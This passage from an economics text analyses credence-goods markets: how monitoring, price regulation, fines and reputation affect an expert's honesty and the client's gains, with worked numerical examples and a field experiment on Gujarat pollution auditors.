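This exceeds 3 only when $\chi$ is above 0.5. Below that level, the expert does just as well with prices of 4 and 6. Write $q_0$ for the probability of a serious problem, $\Delta c$ for the difference between the two treatments' costs (here 2) and $\Delta l$ for the difference between the two problems' losses (here 6). The critical level that Hu and Lei derive is then

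$$\chi^*=\frac{1-q_0\,\Delta l/\Delta c}{1-q_0}.$$

| Credibility | Expert's payoff at fixed prices of 4 and 7 | Chosen price of the serious treatment | Expert's payoff with chosen prices | Client's highest possible gain with chosen prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6.31 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 8.29 | 3.64 | 0 |
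| 1 | 3.4 | 10 | 3.8 | 0 |

(At credibility of 0.5 or less, prices above 6 would earn the expert the same 3 but leave the client with nothing.)

When prices are fixed, the expert uses extra credibility to lie more. As $\chi$ rises from 0.75 to 1, the share of minor problems that the expert reports truthfully under its announced rule falls from 100% to 75%. An expert who sets its own prices instead uses the extra credibility to charge more, and its announced rule stays fully truthful at every level of credibility above 0.5.

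The expert sets prices that leave the client with no gain, so it receives the entire surplus and bears the cost of any waste. Each unneeded serious treatment costs 2 more than the minor treatment that would have worked. A free expert still recommends these treatments, because once the prices are posted, the serious treatment pays better. It does so in a share $0.8(1-\chi)$ of all cases, which reduces the surplus from 3.8 to $2.2+1.6\chi$. A less truthful rule would only add to the waste.

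The expert will now pay nothing to raise credibility from 0 to 0.5, but above 0.5 each additional percentage point is worth 0.016 per client, so complete monitoring is worth 0.8 per client. If the cost of monitoring were proportional to its intensity, the expert would buy complete monitoring when it cost less than 0.8 per client and none otherwise.

When the expert sets its own prices, its payoff no longer drops suddenly as credibility falls, because it can lower its price to keep clients buying. But it can do so only if it anticipates the fall. The best price is always the highest that clients will accept, which leaves no margin for error. At a credibility of 0.9, for example, the expert charges 8.29 and earns 3.64, but if credibility falls slightly after it has posted that price, its payoff drops to 3.

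### Why monitoring may not help the client

Once credibility passes 0.5, the client's highest possible gain falls from 0.8 to 0, and more monitoring never restores it. Total surplus can fall too. With prices of 4 and 6 and honest advice, the client and the expert share a surplus of 3.8. When credibility is just above 0.5, they share only about 3, because around 40 percent of clients pay for a serious treatment they don't need. The surplus returns to 3.8 only when monitoring is complete, and then the expert gets all of it.

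Hu and Lei conclude that client protection doesn't justify monitoring experts who are free to set their own prices. This doesn't mean that monitoring always harms the client. Below the critical level, the client may gain anything from 0 to 0.8. At prices of 4 and 6, the expert earns the same from both treatments, so it could recommend the serious one for half of all minor problems, which would leave the client with no gain. Monitoring takes away the client's gain only if the expert would otherwise have been honest when it had nothing to gain by lying. Much of the research on credence goods assumes such honesty, and Hu and Lei say the outcome will depend on the institutional setting.

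In this example, monitoring can't make clients worse off if the probability of a serious problem is above 1/3, because they get no surplus without it. Suppose half of all problems are serious. An unmonitored expert sells the serious treatment to everyone for 7 and earns 4, out of a possible surplus of 5. With monitoring, the expert earns $4+\chi$ and clients still get no surplus, but fewer of them receive treatment they don't need.

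### Regulating the prices instead

A regulator could set prices that give both treatments the same margin. In the original example, prices of 2 and 4 leave the expert a margin of 1 on each. The expert can then tell the truth, and the client's gain is $0.8\cdot2+0.2\cdot6=2.8$. Hu and Lei show that, at any fixed prices, monitoring intensity does not change the client's best outcome among the expert's favourite equilibria. A regulator who controls prices therefore does not need to monitor on the client's behalf.

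Small pricing errors can greatly reduce the client's gain, however. Suppose the regulator tries to help clients by cutting the price of the minor treatment from 2 to 1.9. The serious treatment now has the higher margin, and clients prefer it if they think the problem is serious with probability at least 0.21. Since the prior is 0.2, the expert hardly has to persuade them. With credibility as low as 0.06, the expert can sell the serious treatment to about 95 percent of clients. The client's gain falls from 2.8 to 1.3, the same as with no advice.

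Cutting the price of the serious treatment from 4 to 3.9 instead makes the expert prefer to sell the minor treatment. The expert's advice then no longer helps clients tell serious problems from minor ones, and the client's gain again falls to 1.3. In both cases, a price cut of 0.1 lowers the client's gain by 1.5 because the expert is no longer willing to disclose.

The regulator therefore needs to know the difference between the two treatments' costs quite precisely to set equal margins. The example probably exaggerates the danger, since it assumes that an expert will mislead clients for an extra 0.1. Someone who disliked lying even slightly would still tell the truth. But regulators often misjudge costs by much more than 0.1, and a larger difference in margins would tempt more experts.

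### Monitoring that the client can see

In Hu and Lei's variant where the client can see whether the monitor was at work, the expert still posts prices before anyone knows whether the rule will bind.

In the worked example, the expert now charges 4 and 10 and announces a fully truthful rule. When clients see that the rule binds, they believe every report, and the expert earns the full 3.8. When they see that it doesn't, they accept a recommendation of the serious treatment only three-sevenths of the time, so the expert earns 3 from either recommendation. At $\chi=0.75$ the expert's average payoff is

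$$0.75\cdot3.8+0.25\cdot3=3.6,$$

compared with 3.4 if clients can't see whether the monitor is at work.

With prices fixed at 4 and 7, the expert would instead earn less if clients could see the monitoring, $0.75\cdot3.4+0.25\cdot3=3.3$ rather than 3.4. Visible monitoring is more valuable when the expert sets the prices, because the expert can charge 10 to clients who know that the report is true.

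The better arrangement also depends on how common serious problems are. When monitoring is hidden, an expert who escapes it sells unneeded treatments, wasting 2 for each client with a minor problem. When monitoring is visible, an expert who escapes it doesn't oversell, but suspicious clients sometimes refuse the serious treatment when they need it. This costs an average of 4 for each client with a serious problem. If $q_0$ is the share of serious problems, the two losses are $2(1-q_0)$ and $4q_0$. They are equal at $q_0=1/3$, and above that the expert prefers hidden monitoring. If half of all problems are serious and $\chi=0.75$, the expert earns 4.75 with hidden monitoring and 4.5 with visible monitoring.

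The client gains nothing from visible monitoring at any intensity between 0 and 1, whereas hidden monitoring at intensities below 0.5 could leave the client with up to 0.8. Consumer advocates who ask for visible monitoring may therefore be helping experts raise their prices.

A hidden safeguard can't always create trust. In the contracting model of *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), one party doesn't know how firmly the other can commit to its promises. A party with strong commitment power then gets no better terms than one with the weakest, and a credit rating helps only if it can sometimes rule out the weakest type. In Hu and Lei's model, by contrast, clients respond to a recommendation's average credibility, so an unmonitored expert benefits from the possibility that they were monitored.

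### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Hu and Lei's expert is a monopolist. If several experts compete and clients can verify the treatment, the standard theory predicts low and equal margins, so an expert loses no profit by being honest. In the worked example, competition could push prices down towards 1 and 3, giving clients nearly all of the 3.8. Clients can also compare experts' advice. *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018) finds that clients lose less by checking an expert's honesty with second opinions than by rejecting a monopolist's recommendations. Both arguments weaken the case for monitoring where competition works well.

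In practice, though, verifiable treatments and competition may not be enough. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei 2025), groups of four experts competed online for four clients. With human experts, about two-thirds of clients approached an expert whether or not the treatment was verifiable, although theory predicted that all of them would. The share rose to about 80 percent when experts were liable for solving the problem. Most experts treated clients honestly, but about 30 percent intended to cheat at least one client. Equal margins seem to reassure clients less than the theory predicts.

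The choice of equilibrium matters even more. Suppose $\chi=0.75$, the expert charges 4 and 7, and the announced rule is fully truthful. As in the running example, there is also a perverse equilibrium in which a free expert mislabels both kinds of problem and nobody buys anything. A cautious expert can rule this out by charging just under 4 and just under 6.57. The expert then earns about 3.23, and the client gains about 0.17.

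Without monitoring, an equally cautious expert has to allow for clients ignoring its advice. The most it can be sure of earning is 2.2, by selling the serious treatment to everyone for just under 5.2, which leaves the client with almost no gain. If experts set prices this cautiously, monitoring at 0.75 benefits both sides. The case against monitoring therefore depends heavily on the expert being able to count on its favourite equilibrium.

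The model also has no penalties for an expert who escapes the monitor and lies. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, falsifying results usually carries harsher penalties than hiding or delaying them. To see what a penalty would change, suppose there is no monitor, but an expert who sells the serious treatment to a client with a minor problem pays an expected fine of $f$.

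The expert will now tell the truth as long as the serious treatment's margin is at most $f$ higher than the minor treatment's. For any fine up to 4, it can therefore charge 4 for the minor treatment and $6+f$ for the serious one. With a fine of 1, the serious treatment can be priced at 7, so the expert earns 3.2 and the client gets 0.6 from an honest recommendation. With a fine of 4, the price can rise to 10, and the expert takes the full 3.8. Fines avoid the waste caused by random monitoring, but an expert who sets its own prices can still use the extra trust to charge more.

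Finally, Hu and Lei treat the monitoring intensity as given and free. An expert who had to buy monitoring might spend up to 0.8 per client on a complete system. If the expert would otherwise have charged 4 and 6 and told the truth, the system would move 0.8 from each client to the expert without adding to the total surplus, and society would lose whatever the system costs to run.

### Evidence from environmental auditors

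*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on monitoring and pay, run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report in the plant's favor.

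The experiment covered 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of them randomly assigned to a reformed system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to cover the cost of a proper audit.
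- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched those of the engineers.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. These checks showed that auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate emissions from boilers, auditors reported 73 percent of readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

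Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms choosing to work under the reform.

In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and the cost of reducing it.

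The auditors in Gujarat differ from Hu and Lei's expert in several ways, so these results don't necessarily contradict Hu and Lei's argument that monitoring doesn't help the client. The regulator relies on the auditors' reports but doesn't buy treatment from the auditors, so they can't respond to greater trust by charging the regulator more. The reform also fixed the auditors' fees and stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, which removed much of the reason to lie. Hu and Lei's expert, by contrast, always has a reason to lie if one treatment has a higher margin.

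The checks in Gujarat also worked differently from those in Hu and Lei's model. In the model, a monitor corrects only the reports it reaches, so checking 20 percent of reports could remove at most a fifth of the false ones. In Gujarat, engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings, and the results later affected the auditors' pay. The auditors might also have feared losing their licences. Since they didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat, they had a reason to be accurate in all of them.

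The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much the checks achieved on their own. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as these payments began. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing, and something else may have changed then. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

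### Disclosing what an AI expert aims for

Erlei also tested a kind of announced rule, in markets where human experts could let an AI model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model) set their prices and choose their clients' treatments. In one version, experts could choose the model's objective, such as maximizing their own income or their combined income with the client. When experts had no liability and clients couldn't verify the treatment, 80 percent of clients approached an expert if they could see the chosen objective, compared with 66 percent if they couldn't. Visible objectives also raised the market's surplus from 52 to 74 percent of the possible total, and most of the gain went to clients. In Hu and Lei's monopoly, by contrast, the expert captures all the gains from credibility. The results differ partly because clients here could choose a competitor with a better objective. The share of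 clients who chose a self-interested AI expert fell from 53 to 11 percent when they could see its objective. But experts earned the most when the AI had to maximize their income and clients couldn't see this, so they may not disclose objectives voluntarily. Erlei didn't tell the experts that clients might see their choices, so the experiment doesn't show which objectives they would choose under a disclosure rule.

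## Can a reputation for honesty replace commitment?

Monitoring costs money, and somebody has to run it. An expert who advises successive clients may not need a monitor, because clients can compare the expert's earlier reports with what happened. An expert who cares about future business then has a reason to be honest today.

### How reputation differs from credibility

An honest type is an expert who follows a fixed rule that is truthful or mostly truthful. An opportunistic expert is free to lie, and weighs the gain from lying today against the loss of later clients' trust. The expert's reputation, written $\beta$, is the probability the client currently assigns to the expert being the honest type.

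For any single client, $\beta$ works much like credibility. Suppose both kinds of expert say "high" in every high state, while in low states the honest type says it with probability $\pi_B$ and the opportunistic expert with probability $\pi$. In the running example, the client's belief after "high" is

$$\frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,[\beta\pi_B+(1-\beta)\pi]}.$$

If the honest expert never lies and the opportunistic expert always does, the client acts only if $\beta$ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for $\chi$.

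But an institution sets $\chi$, which stays the same for the next client whatever the expert told this one. Reputation changes with the expert's record, and an opportunistic expert can choose how to affect it. That expert may also lie less than it could, so a client may trust "high" even when $\beta$ is far below 2/3, or even zero.

### A long-lived expert whom everyone knows to be opportunistic

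Suppose there is no honest type, so $\beta=0$. The expert plays the running example with a new client in every period. States are independent across periods, and everyone learns each period's state after the client has decided. The expert's payoff is a weighted average over periods, with weight $1-\delta$ on the current client and $\delta$ on the future, so a higher $\delta$ means a more patient expert.

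Honesty can now be an equilibrium. Clients act on "high" until the expert tells a lie, and ignore every report after that. In a low state, an expert who lies earns $1-\delta$ today and nothing later, while one who is honest earns nothing today and an average of 1/4 from then on, which is worth $\delta/4$. The expert therefore tells the truth if $\delta$ is at least 0.8. Both parties earn 1/4, so clients do better than under the expert's best binding rule, which leaves them with nothing.

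The expert would prefer to lie in a third of low states and earn 1/2. No amount of patience makes this possible. Let $V$ be the expert's highest equilibrium payoff. Low states are three times as common as high ones, so at least one message that the expert sends in low states must leave the client unwilling to act. That message earns 0 today and at most $V$ afterwards, so it is worth at most $\delta V$. If the expert sometimes sends a different message in low states, it must be indifferent between the two, so the other message is worth no more. A high state is worth at most $(1-\delta)+\delta V$. Therefore

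$$V\le\tfrac14\,[(1-\delta)+\delta V]+\tfrac34\,\delta V,$$

which simplifies to $V\le\tfrac14$.

An expert will lie only some of the time only if each lie reduces its future payoff by as much as it gains today. Lying in a third of low states gains an extra action from a quarter of all clients, and the punishments exactly cancel this gain. At $\delta=0.9$, for example, the expert's future payoff has to fall from 0.25 to about 0.14 after a lie, and clients can achieve this by ignoring its next five or six reports.

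When clients stop listening to an expert, nobody receives what the expert loses, and the clients lose useful advice too. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, contrast this with a long-term employment contract, where an employer who cuts a worker's pay after a bad result keeps the money.

Errors in the record lower the payoff further. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study an online seller whose customers leave reviews that are correct with probability $p$. Even an honest seller then gets some bad reviews, and customers must punish these as if they were lies. In the running example, the highest payoff their method gives falls from 1/4 to $(2p-1)/(4p)$, or about 0.22 if 90 percent of reviews are correct.

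Best and Quigley show that, apart from coincidental ties, a patient expert can earn the full commitment value only if clients learn the state without error and the best binding rule involves no randomness. The earlier example in which the client chooses an amount equal to its belief meets both conditions, so a patient expert in that example can earn the full value through repetition. With finitely many actions such cases are rare, because Kamenica and Lin's result implies that an expert whose best rule involves no randomness seldom needs commitment.

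### Records that leave things out

The loss arises because clients can't tell a permitted lie from a forbidden one. One remedy is to let clients see the expert's randomization afterwards. In what Best and Quigley call a "coin and cup", the expert shakes a coin under a cup and looks at it before learning the state. The client lifts the cup only after deciding whether to act.

In the running example, a die would work. The expert says "high" in a low state only if the die shows 1 or 2. Each client still faces a one-in-three chance of a lie, but later clients can see whether the expert broke the rule. They punish only violations, so a patient expert never commits any and earns 1/2. This works only if the expert doesn't control the die. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that an expert who had to reveal the outcome would have a reason to misreport it, so using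 the die itself requires some commitment.

The other remedy is to give clients less information. Best and Quigley propose a review aggregator that publishes only a good or bad rating, not the individual reviews. A good rating lasts for a long run of reports, and then the aggregator tests whether the expert has told too many lies. If so, the rating turns bad for a fixed time, during which clients ignore the expert. Clients don't know when the next test is due.

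Suppose each test covers 1,200 reports, and the expert passes with fewer than 300 lies. About 300 of the states will be high, so an expert who tells the maximum of 299 lies sends about 599 "high" reports, and just over half of them are true. A client who knows only that the rating is good will act on "high". The expert earns almost 1/2. If a bad rating lasts for, say, 2,000 clients, a very patient expert will never risk one.

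The scheme works only if clients can't see where the expert is in the cycle. An expert who discounts the future would rather tell its 299 lies early, so it would say "high" in each of the first 400 or so periods. If clients could count the reports, they would ignore these messages. Because they can't, they respond to the average over the cycle.

The version published in 2024, *Persuasion for the long run*, extends this to any form of communication that the expert prefers to one-shot cheap talk. Coarse public statistics can support every such form without punishment that lowers payoffs.

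Best and Quigley compare their aggregator with a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. These changes fit their model, but they also fit Lin and Liu's, because the brokerages had to publish how often they said "buy" rather than how often they were right.

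Even a well-designed record makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because clients could still ignore every report. If they all do, the expert has no way to persuade them to listen.

### What a small chance of honesty guarantees

An expert can avoid such an equilibrium if clients think it might be an honest type. Fudenberg and Levine (1989, 1992) showed this for long-lived players in general. If clients give the honest type any positive probability, a sufficiently patient opportunistic expert earns at least roughly what it would get by committing to the honest type's rule. This holds in every equilibrium because the expert can always imitate that type.

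Suppose the honest type never lies, and clients initially believe there is only a 1 percent chance that the expert is honest. To keep the argument short, suppose also that the opportunistic expert would say "high" in every high state. Now suppose the opportunistic expert decides to tell the truth every time.

A doubtful client, one who isn't sure to act on "high", must think that "high" arrives in at least a third of low states. That client expects "low" in at most two-thirds of them, while the honest type would say "low" in all of them. So each time the expert admits to a low state in front of a doubtful client, Bayes's rule multiplies its reputation by at least 3/2. After eleven such reports, its reputation is above 0.86, which exceeds the 2/3 needed for clients to act on "high" whatever an opportunistic expert would do. The expert therefore faces at most about 15 doubtful clients on average,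 including those who arrive in high states. A very patient expert loses almost nothing from this and earns at least about 1/4.

The 1992 paper covers honest types whose rules involve chance, a case that matters more here. Suppose the honest type lies in 30 percent of low states. An expert who imitates it loses reputation with each lie and gains it with each admission of bad news, but its reputation doesn't fall on average. Clients who expect behaviour clearly different from the honest type's tend to revise their expectations as they see the record, so they can't be wrong in this way often. The expert can secure about $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot0.3=0.475$.

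As the honest type's rule approaches the best binding rule, the guarantee approaches 1/2. In the game without types, the expert's payoff is at most 1/4. Adding an honest type with even a tiny probability raises it to almost 1/2, a contrast that Mathevet and colleagues describe as a puzzle.

The guarantee relies on clients drawing the right conclusions from the record. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers clients who are unsure both what type of expert they face and how the evidence they see comes about. If they are even slightly too sceptical that an honest type explains the evidence, the benefit of reputation can disappear. A patient expert then earns no more than it would if clients knew it was opportunistic.

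Doubts can also develop over time. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), clients at first accept the rule that the expert announces, but bad experiences may lead them to switch to another explanation of the expert's messages and stop responding. In the running example, half of the "high" reports under the best binding rule are false, so clients have many bad experiences. An expert who faces such clients may do better by disclosing everything.

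### How an opportunistic expert manages its reputation

Fudenberg and Levine's argument shows what payoff the expert could secure by imitating the honest type, but not what the expert does in equilibrium. The expert can't imitate that type forever in equilibrium, because clients who expected this would trust every report, and the expert would then do better by lying more.

Mathevet and colleagues work out the best equilibrium for the opportunistic expert in a model with the same structure as the running example. The honest type says "high" in every high state and in a fixed share of low states, below the 1/3 that the best binding rule allows. They compute the equilibrium payoffs for many combinations of prior, patience and honest type. One of their main cases has a prior of 1/4, an honest type that lies in a fifth of low states and $\delta=0.98$.

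The expert's reputation changes only when the state is low, because both types of expert say "high" when it is high. The opportunistic type lies more often than the honest type, so a lie lowers the expert's reputation and honest bad news raises it. A patient expert's behaviour depends on which of three ranges its reputation is in.

| Reputation | Opportunistic expert in a low state | Client on hearing "high" | Cost of a lie |
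|---|---|---|---|
| Low | lies just often enough to leave the client indifferent | acts | lower reputation and an added punishment |
| Middle | lies less often than that | acts, and strictly prefers to | lower reputation only |
| Very high | always lies | acts | lower reputation, but too small a loss to deter lying |

At low reputations, the client expects an expert to say "high" in exactly a third of low states and "low" in the other two thirds. The honest type says "low" in 80 percent of low states, so an honest "low" multiplies the expert's reputation by $0.8/\tfrac23=1.2$. A lie multiplies it by $0.2/\tfrac13=0.6$. An expert with a reputation of 0.10 therefore moves to 0.12 after an honest "low" and to 0.06 after a lie.

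As before, the expert must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. At $\delta=0.98$, its future payoff has to be about 0.02 higher after an honest "low" than after a lie. When its reputation is low, the rise in reputation from 0.06 to 0.12 is worth less than that, so the equilibrium has to add a punishment like the ones in the game without types. The punishment wastes some of the expert's payoff.

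In the middle range, the difference in reputation is worth enough by itself. If the expert lies more often, "low" becomes stronger evidence that it is the honest type and "high" in a low state becomes stronger evidence that it is not, so each report affects its reputation more. The expert lies just often enough to make the difference worth 0.02.

An honest type solves the puzzle because an expert who admits bad news then goes on to a better future than it had before. Without an honest type, the best possible future is the same after every report, so clients can make the expert indifferent between lying and telling the truth only by giving it a worse future after a lie. Mathevet and colleagues compare reputation to an inventory that the expert builds up by forgoing a client's action today and runs down by taking one. The expert later recovers what it gives up today, so no value is lost.

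When its reputation is in the very high range, the expert has little left to gain and lies in every low state. This uses up its reputation, but the expert earns more than the commitment value while it lasts. At $\delta=0.98$, the expert does this only once its reputation is high enough to give it an average future payoff of at least 0.98.

Some of this rests on computation instead of proof. Mathevet and colleagues assume in their proofs that the expert's best payoff rises with its reputation, which held in every case they computed. This isn't obvious, because the worst equilibrium payoff usually rises with reputation too. Clients therefore can't punish an expert with a good reputation as harshly, which could have made honesty harder to sustain.

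### Convergence to the persuasion rule

As the expert becomes very patient, the low and very high ranges shrink until the middle range covers almost every reputation. The probability that the expert lies in a low state approaches 1/3 throughout that range, and clients always act on "high". The opportunistic expert then behaves as if it had bound itself to the best rule. (The proof assumes that a patient expert lies more at higher reputations, which was true in all but one of the computed cases.)

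The expert's behaviour converges to the best binding rule whatever the honest type does. If the honest type lies in a fifth of low states, a patient opportunistic expert still lies in about a third of them.

The expert's payoff depends on the honest type, because an expert who lies more often than the honest type gradually loses its reputation. Earlier work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson implies that the reputation eventually disappears, after which the expert earns at most 1/4. How much this loss matters depends on how quickly it happens.

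Mathevet and colleagues have a neat way to calculate the payoff. In every low state the expert is indifferent between lying and honesty, so any pattern of the two gives the same payoff, including one that keeps its reputation steady. With a lie multiplying reputation by 0.6 and an honest "low" by 1.2, the share $s$ of low states in which the expert can lie satisfies

$$0.6^{\,s}\times1.2^{\,1-s}=1,$$

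so $s$ is about 0.263. The expert's payoff is $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot0.263$, or about 0.447. The same calculation works for other honest types.

| Low states in which the honest type lies | Payoff from imitating the honest type | Best equilibrium payoff of a very patient expert |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| 30% | 0.475 | 0.487 |
| just under 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

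A reputation for complete honesty has the least long-run value to the expert, since a single lie destroys it. It rules out equilibria in which clients ignore the expert forever, but it can't raise a very patient expert's average payoff above 1/4. The expert can earn more only if clients think they may be facing a type that sometimes lies.

### Why the ideal type can be a bad one to imitate

An expert who isn't extremely patient shouldn't always want clients to think of a type that lies almost a third of the time, although the table seems to suggest otherwise. Mathevet and colleagues find that when $\delta$ is 0.9 or 0.95, the opportunistic expert does strictly better at every reputation up to 0.85 with an honest type that lies in 20 percent of low states than with one that lies in 30 percent.

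But a type close to the ideal is hard to distinguish from an opportunistic expert. If the honest type lies in 30 percent of low states, an honest report of bad news multiplies a low reputation by only 1.05, and a lie multiplies it by 0.9. To raise its reputation from 0.1 to 0.5, the expert needs at least 33 honest reports of bad news in a row, compared with at least nine if the honest type lies in 20 percent of low states.

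An impatient expert won't wait that long. At $\delta=0.9$, its future payoff must be 1/9 higher after honest bad news than after a lie. But the two reports lead to almost the same reputation, so reputation can't create that difference, and clients must use the wasteful punishments of the game without types. Mathevet and colleagues prove that, at any fixed level of patience, if the honest type is close enough to the ideal, the expert earns little more than 1/4 at all but the very highest reputations.

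This affects what experts say about themselves. Suppose there are several honest types, and the expert first announces which type it is. An opportunistic expert has to claim each type some of the time, because clients would fully believe a claim that only an honest type ever made. It makes the more profitable claims more often, so clients trust them less, until all claims are equally profitable. A moderately patient expert will therefore claim the stricter standard of 20 percent more often than the laxer one of 30 percent.

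### Experts who may dislike lying

Assuming that honest types follow a fixed rule is convenient but unrealistic. Pei replaces them with experts who all make deliberate choices but differ in how much they dislike lying. Each false report lowers the expert's payoff by $c$, which only the expert knows. Every possible $c$ is below 1, the value of the client's action to the expert, so any of these experts would lie to a client who believed its reports.

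If clients knew the cost, even the most patient expert would earn at most 1/4. When they don't, an expert with cost $c$ can earn more. Pei's formula for its highest payoff becomes, in the running example,

$$\frac14\left(1+\frac{2(\bar c-c)}{1+\bar c}\right),$$

where $\bar c$ is the highest cost that clients think possible. An expert who doesn't mind lying at all can earn 1/3 if $\bar c$ is 0.2, 5/12 if it is 0.5 and almost 1/2 if it is close to 1. It doesn't matter how likely clients think the highest cost is, provided that the expert is patient enough.

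An expert profits from being mistaken for someone with more scruples. If the most scrupulous type never lied, a single lie would show that the expert was not that type. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the most scrupulous type sometimes lies too, so a less scrupulous expert can lie, lose some trust and then rebuild it. The most scrupulous type has nobody more scrupulous to imitate and earns only 1/4.

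Unlike Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, these payoffs are the most the expert can get, and worse equilibria exist. Pei also shows that in the expert's best equilibria, no expert randomizes between lying and honesty in every period. Some experts therefore reach the commitment value on average over time without ever settling into the best binding rule.

Clients may also think that some experts have a lying cost above 1 and so would never mislead them for the sake of a single action. This belief can hurt less scrupulous experts. An expert whose cost is slightly above 1 will lie occasionally only if doing so is at least as good for it as the alternatives. If clients think an expert with even stronger scruples is possible, imitating that expert becomes attractive, so the one with the lower cost lies less. Less scrupulous experts then have fewer chances to lie without standing out. They can all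 reach their commitment values only if the highest and lowest costs above 1 are not too large.

### Clients who never learn the state

So far we have assumed that clients can compare each past report with the truth, but often they can see only what the expert said. A patient who looks up a surgeon may learn how often the surgeon recommended operations, but not how many were necessary.

In the running example, an expert who follows the best binding rule says "high" half the time, and so does one who ignores the state and tosses a coin. A client who sees only past messages can't tell the two apart, but should act on "high" only if it comes from the first. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee then doesn't help the expert, because a long record of saying "high" half the time doesn't establish a reputation for being informative.

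Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, find a condition that restores the guarantee. The honest type's rule must be the opportunistic expert's only best choice among all rules that produce each message as often as it does, however clients might reasonably respond. Clients can then rule out the other rules. They know that an opportunistic expert who says "high" half the time says it in the right states, so a reputation for the right frequency is enough.

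In the running example this condition narrowly fails, because the expert is indifferent among all rules under which it says "high" half the time. This indifference was not a problem in Lin and Liu's model, but it matters if we want to guarantee the expert its payoff in every equilibrium.

A small dislike of lying breaks the tie. Suppose each false report lowers the expert's payoff by 0.01. The best binding rule leads to a false report in a quarter of all periods and the coin toss in half, so the average loss per period is 0.0025 under the rule and 0.005 under the coin toss. Every other way of saying "high" half the time also involves more lies than the best rule. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient expert can then secure nearly the commitment value, even though nobody checks the reports. With more states and actions, the result holds for any rule under which better states, in some ordering,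 lead to higher actions.

Luo and Wolitzky also require the stubborn type that follows the best rule to be sufficiently more likely than other stubborn types that produce the same messages. If clients think an expert who always tosses a coin is just as likely, they can't tell from the record which one they face.

Reputation can fail badly if the expert's incentives favor the opposite of the behavior it wants to be known for. Luo and Wolitzky illustrate this with a defender who wants to be known for fighting only when attacked. Opponents can see whether the defender fought in the past, but not whether it had detected an attack. Suppose it detects attacks with 90 percent accuracy, and fighting after a detected attack lowers its payoff by 0.3. If fighting without detecting an attack lowers its payoff by 0.5, opponents can infer that it mostly fights when it has detected one, and a patient defender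 secures at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. If the reduction is only 0.2, they infer that it mostly fights when it hasn't detected an attack, and its payoff can be as low as about 0.37 when it has little initial reputation.

### Keeping promises that may prove impossible

A mechanic may also want a reputation for keeping promises, such as finishing a repair by Friday. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study promises about the expert's own actions when some of those actions may turn out to be impossible. They mention Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers and then found that foreign losses had used up the money.

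In their main example, a firm's cost of supplying high quality is low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. Supplying high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when the cost is low and −1 when it is high. The firm announces the quality it intends to supply, and customers buy only if they expect high quality. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality would earn 0 on average. A firm with a reputation for keeping its word could promise high quality only when the cost is low and make no sale otherwise, earning 1/2 on average.

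The honest type here chooses what to promise and keeps its word whenever it can. It might never make the promise that the opportunistic firm would like to make, and customers could then take that promise as a sign of opportunism and ignore it. If every action is always possible, there are equilibria in which both types of firm earn nothing.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that occasional constraints solve this problem. Suppose the firm can sometimes choose only from a limited set of actions, and that this could be any set. An honest firm will then sometimes make each possible promise, so no promise proves that a firm is dishonest. Customers who doubt a promise must think they may be dealing with an opportunist who would break it, so they trust the firm more when it keeps its word. If the firm is patient enough and usually knows what it can do when it makes a promise, it earns at least about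 its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

The firm damages its reputation when it makes a promise it can't keep, even if it intended to keep it. There is therefore no upper limit on the number of periods of distrust, unlike in Fudenberg and Levine's argument, but these periods become rare as the firm's knowledge of its constraints improves. The result also holds when the record of kept and broken promises contains errors.

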